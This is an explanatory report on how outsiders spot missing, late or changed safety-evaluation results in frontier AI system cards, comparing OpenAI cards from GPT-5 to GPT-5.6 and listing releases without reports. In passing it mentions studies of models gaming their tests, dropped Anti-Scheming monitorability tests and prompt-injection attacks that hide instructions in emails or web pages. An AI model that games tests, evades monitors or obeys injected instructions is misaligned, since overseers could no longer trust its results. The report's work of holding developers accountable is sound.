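# How outsiders detect omitted or altered evaluation results in frontier AI model documentation

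## What model documentation is and how a result can go missing

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test each model before release and publish some of the results, mainly in a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The underlying records, such as test logs and raw scores, usually stay inside the company. Outsiders who suspect that a company omitted a result from its card or altered one therefore have to look for other evidence: an older card, a public promise, an archived web page, an independent test or a former employee's account.

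### System cards and safety frameworks

Some developers call a system card a model card. The two names mean the same thing, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) uses them interchangeably. The core of a system card is its evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, each with a stated task set and scoring rule. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

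Model cards vary widely in length and detail. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from leading developers, credits OpenAI's GPT-5 card with the most extensive safety-evaluation sections, including biological risk assessments and attack exercises by several external organisations. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card has the most granular reporting, including studies of how the model games its tests. The card for Anthropic's later Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of nine AI providers. Documentation outside this small group is thinner. Across 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* found technical categories more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical categories often less than 50% of the time.

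The company that trains and sells a model also writes its model card, chooses the tests and decides which results to include, even when outside testers take part. The card normally appears on release day, though some have come weeks later.

A safety framework is a standing policy that covers all of a developer's frontier models. It sets out which risks the developer tests for, which capability levels matter and what the developer will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Nine of the twelve set thresholds, meaning capability levels that trigger extra safeguards, and nine specify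 when evaluations take place, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A score near that threshold can delay a product, so its omission deserves more attention than that of a score on a school mathematics test.

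Developers also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced under the same label. An outsider who wants to check a system card against its framework must first establish which text was in force on the day of release.

### What developers have promised and what the law requires

In July 2023 several AI companies accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. The sixth commitment in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) was to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, significant limitations in performance, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

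The wording lets developers limit what they report. Dangerous-capability evaluations belong in the report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the text does not assign that judgment to anyone outside the company. The promise covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a developer can argue that a smaller model, or one that merely matches its rivals, needs no report.

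Sixteen companies, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR counted four more signatories by the end of 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held by an online archive of AI policy documents, obliges each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Two clauses deal with transparency:

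- Clause VII promises "public transparency on the implementation" of the signatory's risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards. It makes an exception where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Signatories should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments.
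- Clause VIII promises an explanation of how, if at all, governments, academics and others take part in assessing the risks of a model and the company's adherence to its framework.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out that the exception limits the transparency promise. The clauses also set no minimum content and no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so outside projects that grade the signatories, such as the Seoul Commitment Tracker, have to make many judgements themselves.

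California has since turned part of this into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's copy of SB 53 (2025) contains four duties that relate to missing results.

- A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Compliance is the duty at issue in the complaint over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.
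- Before or at the moment of deploying a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments under the framework, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. A system card can carry this information.
- A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must not make them about its compliance with its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
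- A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Violations by a large developer carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million each, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which companies are trusted to manage risk and disclose their evidence while government bodies check the claims.

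The statute's reporting duty covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer that drops a test for racial bias therefore does not breach the duty. The duty also requires only summaries, and a summary can be accurate and still omit an unfavorable figure. Developers send assessments of risk from their internal use of models confidentially to a state office, and the law exempts those assessments from public records requests.

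From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow frameworks, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office, which oversees such models, a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

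### Six ways a result can go missing

The examples below are invented. They concern an imaginary developer, Tern, which has just released a model called Tern 4.

1. The developer never ran the test. Tern's framework commits it to test every new model for help with biological weapons. The release date moves forward, the team skips the test, and the system card has no biology section.
2. The developer ran the test and did not report it. Tern gives the model 40 hacking exercises and it solves 31, far more than anyone expected. The card describes two easier tests and leaves this one out.
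3. The developer reported the test for one model and dropped it for the next. The Tern 3 card gave the share of answers that contained invented facts. The Tern 4 card has no such figure and no explanation.
4. Someone changed the number after publication. On Monday the card gives a 38% success rate for attempts to bypass the safeguards. By Thursday the same web page gives 8%, under the same date and without a note.
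5. The figure belongs to a different checkpoint or setting. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model during or after training. Tern tests the January checkpoint, trains the model further, releases the March checkpoint and prints the January score as Tern 4's. A mismatch of setting has the same effect, for instance when Tern tests the model without the web browser that customers get.
6. The report came late or never. Customers can buy access to Tern 4 in March, and the card appears in May. In a real case, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had published no card by April 9, as Nolan and Kahn reported.

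Outsiders can rarely tell from the published documents whether Tern skipped a test or ran it and withheld the result, because the result is missing either way. Skipping a test breaks a promise to run it, which is a very different failing from keeping a known result from readers. A careful critic will therefore allege only that the result is absent.

A mismatch of checkpoint or setting is the hardest of the six to spot, since the card looks complete and every number in it may be true. *Silent Updates* found that seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety metrics, but that no public mechanism links those evaluations to the model customers use. A model's name does not establish that link either. Google's cloud service, for example, offers a Gemini name that always points to the latest stable version, so the model can change while the name stays the same. *Evaluation Cards* (2026),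 a proposal for better reporting, would have evaluators state whether they tested earlier versions without reporting it and whether the reported results come from a version other than the released one. It would also have them address "file-drawer" risks, in which evaluations go unreported and readers see a selected set.

Developers sometimes make the substitution openly. In a proxy evaluation, a developer tests one model or ability and uses the result as evidence about another that it did not test directly. For example, Tern might offer Tern 4's scores as evidence that the smaller Tern 4 Mini is safe. If the card states that reasoning, readers can dispute it. If the card reports Tern 4's scores as Tern 4 Mini's, the case belongs under the fifth heading.

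### Innocent changes

Developers drop many results for good reasons. A test can saturate, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers may also find errors in a benchmark (a standard test that many developers share) and replace it with a corrected or harder version. Scores on the old and new versions are not comparable, so it is reasonable for a developer to stop reporting the old one.

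Saturation is a weaker excuse for omitting a dangerous-capability evaluation. Developers use these tests partly to show that a model falls short of a threshold. Once the model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer show that, and the high score is itself important. A developer that retires such a test should report the final score and name the test that replaced it.

A developer may also withhold a result because it would help attackers. For example, a card should not reveal which questions about a pathogen the safeguards fail to block. The White House text, the Seoul commitments and SB 53 all allow for this, but only SB 53 requires a published description of what the developer removed and why. Under the voluntary commitments, readers may be unable to tell whether a result was withheld for safety or for the developer's convenience.

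Developers also change reported numbers for innocent reasons. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 explicitly corrects an error in the company's earlier reporting, as a good correction should. But a missing note does not prove concealment. Zhu draws on the sociology of organisations to explain how a change can go unrecorded without anyone intending it. In a company of specialists, the people who write up a revision record only the changes they know about. Outsiders usually can't determine intent, but they can establish whether the result is gone, whether the developer said so, and whether the reason it gave holds up.

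### Reference points and outcomes

Readers cannot detect an omission from one document alone. They need something to compare it with, which may be an earlier document, a promise, an archived copy, an independent result or an internal record. Tern's card, for example, looks complete until the reader learns that it lacks a table the Tern 3 card had.

Outsiders can check a model's documentation against other material from the developer. They can compare a system card with the previous one to find tests that were dropped, and compare the list of released models with the list of published cards to find releases with no report. They can also check the safety framework for tests that the developer promised but did not report. To find numbers that changed after publication, they can use snapshots, which are dated copies of a web page or file kept by an archive or a monitoring service.

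Reporting checklists describe what a good model card should contain, and scorecards and trackers apply a common list to many companies. These can show that a card has no results in a category, but not whether the developer ever had any. Independent tests of the released model can contradict a published figure or reveal an ability the card doesn't mention, although the testers may have used different settings. Insiders, and the reporters who speak to them, can describe what happened before release. Courts, legislators and regulators can sometimes compel a company to produce its internal records. Insider accounts and compelled records are the main ways to tell whether a company skipped a test or withheld its result.

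An alleged omission can end in one of four ways, and Tern's missing hacking test could meet any of them.

- Confirmed: the developer admits the omission, or the evidence proves it. Tern concedes that it ran the test and left it out, or a court filing contains the score.
- Disputed: the developer contests the allegation and gives reasons. Tern replies that the 40 exercises were a trial of the test itself and were never an evaluation of the model.
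- Mistaken: the allegation turns out to be wrong. The result was in an appendix that the critic had missed.
- Unresolved: there is no answer yet. Tern does not reply, and no further evidence appears.

If a company doesn't respond, the case remains unresolved, however suspicious the silence looks. A confirmed omission establishes only that the result was missing or altered. Showing that someone meant to mislead requires separate evidence. The outcome of a case can change if the company replies late or its files become available through a lawsuit.

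## Comparing one system card with the next

Developers reuse most of their tests from one model to the next, so the previous system card is the closest comparison for a new one. Comparing the two requires only public documents, and anyone can check the result. But it produces many false alarms, because developers rename tests, replace easy ones with harder ones and rescore old models.

### How to compare two cards

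1. Fix the date of each text. Developers edit cards after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out in August 2025, but OpenAI added its section on chain-of-thought evaluations (tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing) on April 24, 2026. A reader working from the live page would credit the August card with tests it did not contain.
2. List every evaluation in each card, including those by outside testers and those in footnotes and appendices.
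3. Match the lists. For each test, compare the name, the version, the number of tasks, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the model setting, such as how long the model may reason before it answers.
4. Mark each test as kept, changed, renamed, dropped with a reason or dropped without one.
5. Look for the missing reasons. They may sit beside the replacement test, in a footnote, in the card of a model released in between, or in the developer's safety framework.
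6. Compare what the two cards report for the older model. If its score has moved, the test or the model has changed.

Test names are an unreliable way to match results between system cards. In the GPT-5 card, "OpenAI PRs" tested whether a model could replicate real pull requests (proposed changes to a company's code). Seven months later, OpenAI's list had no test by that name but included "Monorepo-Bench", which asks a model to replicate "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. These are probably the same test or closely related, but OpenAI does not connect them where it introduces the newer one, so a careful reader marks the match as a guess. Table position is also unreliable. Google notes in its Gemini 3.1 Pro card that the order of its table changed, and anyone comparing row by row would mistake a moved result for a missing one.

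The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI has a 60-question quiz on the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, and models refuse to answer some of the questions. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 83.8% when it counted them as correct answers. OpenAI's threshold is the expert score of 80%, which falls between the two.

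### OpenAI's biology and cyber tests from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

The table below applies the method to four OpenAI system cards, starting with the GPT-5 card. The others are the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The GPT-5.6 card covers a large model called Sol and two smaller ones, Terra and Luna.

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is an emulated network in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish. "No reason" means OpenAI gives none in the biology or cyber section of that card. A dash means the section does not list the test.

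| Test | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.4 Thinking (Mar 2026) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | GPT-5.6 (Jul 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | | |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Listed | Dropped, no reason | – | – |
| Virology troubleshooting | Changed to a harder format, with a reason | Renamed | Kept, old name restored | Changed: expert comparison raised from 22.1% to 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab protocols) | Listed, with expert scores of 42% and 54% | Changed: only the 54% remains | Kept | Kept |
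| Tacit knowledge quiz | Listed | Changed: refusals scored two ways | Kept | Kept |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Listed | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Biochemistry gain over previous model | – | – | New | Dropped, no reason |
| Protein binding prediction | – | – | New, threshold 50% | Changed: threshold 30% |
| DNA sequence design | – | – | New, threshold 80% | Changed: threshold 90% |
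| Viral shell (AAV capsid) prediction | – | – | – | New |
| **Cyber** | | | | |
| Capture the flag | Over 100 challenges at three levels | Changed: professional level only, with a reason | Kept | Replaced by 63 harder challenges, with a reason |
| Cyber Range | 5 scenarios | Changed: 15 scenarios | Kept | Dropped, no reason |
| CVE-Bench (known flaws in web applications) | – | Listed, 34 of 40 tasks | Kept | Kept |
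| VulnLMP (flaws in widely used software) | – | – | New | Kept |
| ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro | – | – | – | New |
| **Outside testers** | | | | |
| SecureBio (biology) | Listed | – | Listed | Listed |
| Pattern Labs, later renamed Irregular (cyber) | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (both) | – | – | Listed | – |
| UK AI Security Institute (cyber) | – | – | Listed | Listed |

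Three of OpenAI's own tests disappear without a reason in the section that used to hold them, and all three count as unresolved.

The most interesting of the dropped tests is the Cyber Range, which is missing from OpenAI's July 2026 card. In August 2025, GPT-5's main reasoning model could not complete any of the five scenarios without help. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking completed all five and 11 of the expanded set of 15, and in April GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15. OpenAI probably dropped the test because it was nearly saturated, with only one scenario left to solve, but it cited saturation for other tests in the July card and not for this one.

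In March OpenAI named three skills that an attacker needs to cause severe harm and assigned one benchmark to each, using the range to test end-to-end attack automation. It wrote that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating in cybersecurity. Four months later it rated all three GPT-5.6 models High but listed only capture the flag and CVE-Bench as tests for that threshold. Leaving out the range didn't make the models look safer, because OpenAI still gave them the stricter rating. Outside testers filled part of the gap for Sol, which completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts. The card has no equivalent result for Terra or Luna.

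The biochemistry test compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if the score jumped by 30%. GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 percentage points, or 8.29 in its more expensive Pro setting. OpenAI could have run the same questions on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, although the arrival of a new model is a natural reason not to repeat a comparison with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The long-form biorisk questions covered five stages of making a biological weapon, from ideation to release. GPT-5's card included a result for a "helpful-only" variant, which does not refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI concluded that this variant seemed able to pull together information on all five. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card does not include the questions. OpenAI published cards for several models in between, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and any of those could contain the explanation. Comparisons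 should therefore go card by card, because a reader who skips from one flagship model to the next may report a dropped evaluation as unexplained when the developer explained it in between.

None of the three omissions changed a safety rating. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in biology since before GPT-5, so leaving out a High-level biology test could not have kept a model below the High threshold. Tests for the framework's top level, Critical, deserve closer attention because OpenAI uses low scores on them to argue that a model does not need stronger safeguards.

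### Thresholds that move

A developer can change the score that counts as worrying without changing a test's name or questions. For protein binding, OpenAI lowered the threshold from 50% correct in April's GPT-5.5 card to 30% in the GPT-5.6 card, which is stricter. For DNA design, it raised the threshold from an 80% win rate over a freely available design tool to 90%, which is more lenient. OpenAI bases both new figures on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of its own specialists. It doesn't give the old figures beside the new ones, so only a reader with the GPT-5.5 card would notice the change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below both new thresholds.

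ProtocolQA shows what readers can miss when a system card drops a comparison figure. The August 2025 GPT-5 card gave two expert baselines for this test, a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%, and every model scored below both. The later cards give only the consensus score. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, and OpenAI correctly reported that all models fell short of the threshold. That score was also the first by an OpenAI model in these four cards to pass the expert median. Nothing was hidden, since both numbers are public, but a reader of the July card alone would not learn that a model had passed the median.

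The outside testers also change between releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.5 for biology and cyber. The biology and cyber sections for GPT-5.6 contain no CAISI results, and OpenAI does not say there whether CAISI declined, ran out of time or tested the model without publishing.

### When an older model's score changes

Cards usually print the new model's score beside those of its predecessors, but the older models' scores often differ from those in their own cards. The GPT-5 card notes that comparison values come from the latest versions of live models and "may vary slightly from values published at launch". Later cards repeat the note, and OpenAI has since made it stronger. The GPT-5.6 card adds that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from outside its tables "should generally not be considered directly comparable".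 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has nearly the same warning.

A model's score on the same benchmark can change by several points from one report to the next. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI scores against written criteria. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 62.6% for GPT-5.4 and 63.3% for GPT-5.2, a gap of less than one point. In April, it reported 55.7% for GPT-5.4 and 60.7% for GPT-5.2, a gap of five points. OpenAI explained that it had moved to an updated implementation and recomputed the older scores. It also introduced a separate adjustment that penalises long answers, which lowers GPT-5.4's score to 54.0%.

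The updated implementation may not fully explain the change. The average length of GPT-5.4's answers fell from 3,311 to 2,275 characters between the two cards, while GPT-5.2's hardly changed. So GPT-5.4 was giving different answers in April, either because OpenAI had updated the model or because it ran the model in another setting. This is the mismatch of checkpoint or setting described earlier, and outsiders could see it only because two cards reported results for the same model.

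Results from outside testers also change between cards. GPT-5.5 completed the UK institute's corporate-network attack in 1 of 10 attempts according to the April card and 2 of 10 according to the July card, where OpenAI gives no reason for the difference next to the figure. Irregular's average for GPT-5.5 on simulated network attacks went from 98% to 100%. These changes are small enough that another round of attempts could by itself produce them, but they leave no single GPT-5.5 score to quote for either test.

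The GPT-5 card shows how much the number of attempts can matter. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, had failed a simple cyber-range scenario in all 16 attempts reported in its own card. OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts and it succeeded once. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of 16 failures in 16 attempts is (29/30)^16, or about 58%, so the first result was more likely than not even if the model hadn't changed. OpenAI noted the difference itself and attributed it to the larger number of attempts.

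The worst errors come from comparing a figure in one card with a figure in an earlier card. In April OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns (56 in 100,000) would violate its harassment policy. In July it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no statistically significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the same pipeline, even though the two published estimates differ by a factor of more than six. It had rebuilt the pipeline between the two cards, and it acknowledged that this made it infeasible to check fairly whether the April forecasts had come true.

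The safe rule is to compare models only within a single table, and to compare tables only to learn whether the test changed.

### Saturated tests and their replacements

The clearest innocent replacement in OpenAI's cards is its test for disallowed content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes. The older "Standard" set had become so easy that recent models passed nearly all of it. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI published those results next to results from a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, which it had built from difficult examples of real use, and warned that it planned to stop publishing the older set soon. The Standard results were gone by the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, but each later card repeats the explanation, so a reader who finds only the newer set can trace the change in a few minutes.

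The overlap makes this good practice because one card included both tests, so readers could see how a model that looked almost perfect on the old set did on the new one. In July 2026, OpenAI instead replaced its capture-the-flag challenges with 63 that an earlier model had rarely solved, and ran older models on the new set for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the new set, which was therefore nearly saturated when it first appeared.

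OpenAI gave reasons for many other removals. It replaced a set of standard jailbreak attempts with a test in which the attacker adapts over several messages. It said it removed two image tests because its disallowed-content tests covered the same harms. Readers can often check such reasons against the last published scores.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two tests of resistance to it, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", saying that recent models had saturated them. The July scores support this reason better for Connectors, where GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect 1.000, than for Search and Function-Calling, where Sol scored 0.910 and Luna 0.897. Failing about one time in ten is far from saturation for a security test. Astra may have closed the gap, but its prompt-injection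 section has no score on either test. The section does include results from a stronger automated attacker, which Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, so OpenAI has hardly made its testing easier.

The reason for dropping a test can also weaken an earlier card. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The best score in the March card was 8.33%. OpenAI used such low scores to argue that its models were below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In July it dropped the test because some problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. That is a sound reason, but it also means that the March and April scores were low partly because the test was broken, so they were weaker evidence of safety than they had seemed. OpenAI did not point this out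 when it explained the change in the July card.

The timing of a test's removal can also raise suspicion. In the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, two tests of how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, Anti-Scheming and Memory, showed substantial declines. After reviewing the failures by hand, OpenAI blamed much of the decline on faulty grading and announced that it would drop both tests until it had better versions. The April card for GPT-5.5 left them out. OpenAI's explanation is unusually detailed and names the particular errors, but OpenAI still dropped the tests right after they produced bad results. The section with the announcement is marked as updated on April 24, one day after the GPT-5.5 card appeared, so only an archived copy from March could show that the notice came first.

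OpenAI also stopped reporting one category of the content tests separately. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and attributed the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. In the next card, it merged hate with harassment to remove overlap between them. The merger is reasonable and OpenAI announced it, but readers can no longer track the hate score, the only one that had needed a footnote.

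OpenAI's wording sometimes shows whether it stopped running a test or only stopped reporting it. It wrote that it had "discontinued internal use" of Anti-Scheming and Memory, and that it would "no longer run or report" a version of the cyber range in which the model received the full solution. It wrote only that it would stop publishing the Standard content tests. The sections that dropped the Cyber Range, the biochemistry comparison and the long-form biorisk questions have no such statement, so comparing the cards cannot show whether a score exists or why OpenAI dropped the test. A critic can easily ask the company whether it ran the test on this model and, if so, what the result was.

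### Persuasion

Persuasion, the ability of a model to change what people believe or do, is the clearest case of OpenAI dropping a whole category from its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In the card for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating, after safeguards, at which the framework then allowed a release.

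In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in a new version of the framework. The GPT-5 card, published in August, and the later GPT-5.6 card assess the same three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under this method, the removal counts as an explained drop because OpenAI announced it and gave its reasons. The company said it would deal with persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

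Critics thought OpenAI's reason for the change was a bad one. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. The objection has merit because the old category required a measurement before release and attached a consequence to it, whereas a ban on campaigning and an investigation of a propaganda network both deal with misuse of a model already on sale. OpenAI can fairly answer that persuasion does harm through many small uses, so a single pre-release score is a poor measure of that harm. Even so, readers lost a score they could compare from model to model.

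A search for "persuasion" still finds a mention in GPT-5's system card. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks models to find weaknesses, included persuasion among the harms it examined. OpenAI reported the team's finding that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, o3, across a group of severe risks that also included malware and weapons. But OpenAI gave no separate result for persuasion, so readers can't compare GPT-5's persuasion risk with GPT-4.5's rating.

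## Finding releases that no safety report covers

Some systems reach customers weeks before any safety report covers them, and some never get a report of their own. Outsiders can find these gaps by listing everything a developer has released and checking which document reports safety tests on each exact system and when that document was published. This takes no technical skill, but it is hard to decide what counts as a separate system, because developers sell the same underlying model in several modes and at several prices.

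### How to make the list

1. List every model, mode and price tier that customers can use, with the date on which they first got access. Price lists and launch posts are better sources than a developer's index of system cards, which leaves out whatever has no card.
2. For each entry, find the document that reports safety tests on it and note the publication date.
3. If there is no such document, look for a statement that the developer relies on a proxy evaluation, and note which system it tested instead.
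4. Ask the developer about any entry that remains, and keep the reply with its date.

One card can cover several models in different ways. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI named six models, concentrated on two of them, and put results for other models in an appendix. For gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the main reasoning model with more computation spent on each answer, it relied mostly on a proxy. A card can also cover the right model but report tests at a setting that customers can't use. OpenAI ran GPT-5's dangerous-capability evaluations at a higher verbosity (which controls answer length) than it offered to outside developers.

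The release date can also be disputed, because companies use labels such as "experimental" and "preview". When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, it offered the model first to the US government and collected feedback from testers before a wider release, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, and Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach on October 13 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The report was late if counted from the announcement, but may not have been if counted from general release. A fair list uses the date when any member of the public can use the system and records restricted access separately.

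The table applies the check to seven releases. Where critics made two separate allegations, it classifies each.

| System | First public access | Safety report | Time before critics noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Feb 2, 2025 | Feb 25, 2025 (23 days later) | Unclear | Late report confirmed |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 25, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 (22 days later) | 8 days at most | Late report confirmed; broken promise disputed |
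| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | None planned | 3 days at most | Missing report confirmed; need for one disputed |
| xAI Grok 4 | Jul 9, 2025 | Aug 20, 2025 (42 days later) | About a week | Late report confirmed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 | None for Pro | At least 12 weeks | Claim of an untested model mistaken; missing Pro results unresolved |
| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (upgrade) | Feb 12, 2026 | Feb 19, 2026 (7 days later) | Under 7 days | Late report confirmed; breach of framework disputed |
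| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | Card for GPT-5.4 Thinking only | A few weeks at most | Same as GPT-5.2 Pro |

Critics usually noticed within days when a prominent new model had no card at all. They took about three months to point out that no card covered GPT-5.2 Pro, probably because GPT-5.2 did have a card and few people asked whether it covered the more expensive version.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

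Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI launched it on February 2, 2025 and published its system card on February 25. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card a month later, Nolan and Kahn cited the Deep Research delay as a sign that companies were backsliding on their promises.

Google gave reporters two different explanations for the missing safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On April 2, eight days after the release, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, includes that reply in the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. The explanations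 are compatible, but the second is weak because anyone could use the experimental version for free, and PauseAI describes the "preview" version released with the card on April 16 as essentially the same model.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report later (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, noticed that the card lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. He suggested that Google either had not finished its testing or had a new policy of withholding results until the model reached all users, but readers could not tell which from the card.

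Critics then asked who else had tested the model. The first version of the card did not mention outside testers. On April 28, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them. PauseAI called a protest for June 30, and in August some 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google confirmed to Time that it had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access before the release.

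The strongest case that Google broke its Seoul commitments concerns clause VIII, which asks companies to explain how governments are involved in risk assessment, "if at all". Google could have met it by writing that no government had tested the model before release, but it did not answer Fortune's direct question in April. The late model card is harder to call a breach because the commitments set no deadline.

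OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Two days after GPT-4.1, it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a safety report, and they scored higher on many benchmarks. This partly supports OpenAI's decision under the White House promise, which exempts models behind the frontier. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's safety results could not show that GPT-4.1 was below the same danger thresholds. The results for o3 are better evidence, because if a stronger model falls below a threshold, a weaker one probably does too. But o3's results are poor evidence of how well GPT-4.1 resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, because that depends on each model's own training.

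xAI could not use OpenAI's excuse, because it presented Grok 4 as a frontier model. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published a model card dated August 20, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the omission. xAI also had no finished safety framework at launch. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's February draft was mostly placeholders and that the fuller version came out in August, six months after the company's own deadline. The article covers findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' safety policies.

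### OpenAI's Pro versions

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its reasoning models that take longer to answer and cost much more. In early 2026, two outside researchers evaluating another company's model, Kimi K2.5, meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Thinking for comparison. They accidentally ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $6,000. Without tools, Pro scored 78.3% on Fig-QA, one of the benchmark's tests, about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did with tools. The researchers looked for published safety results to check this against and found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card.

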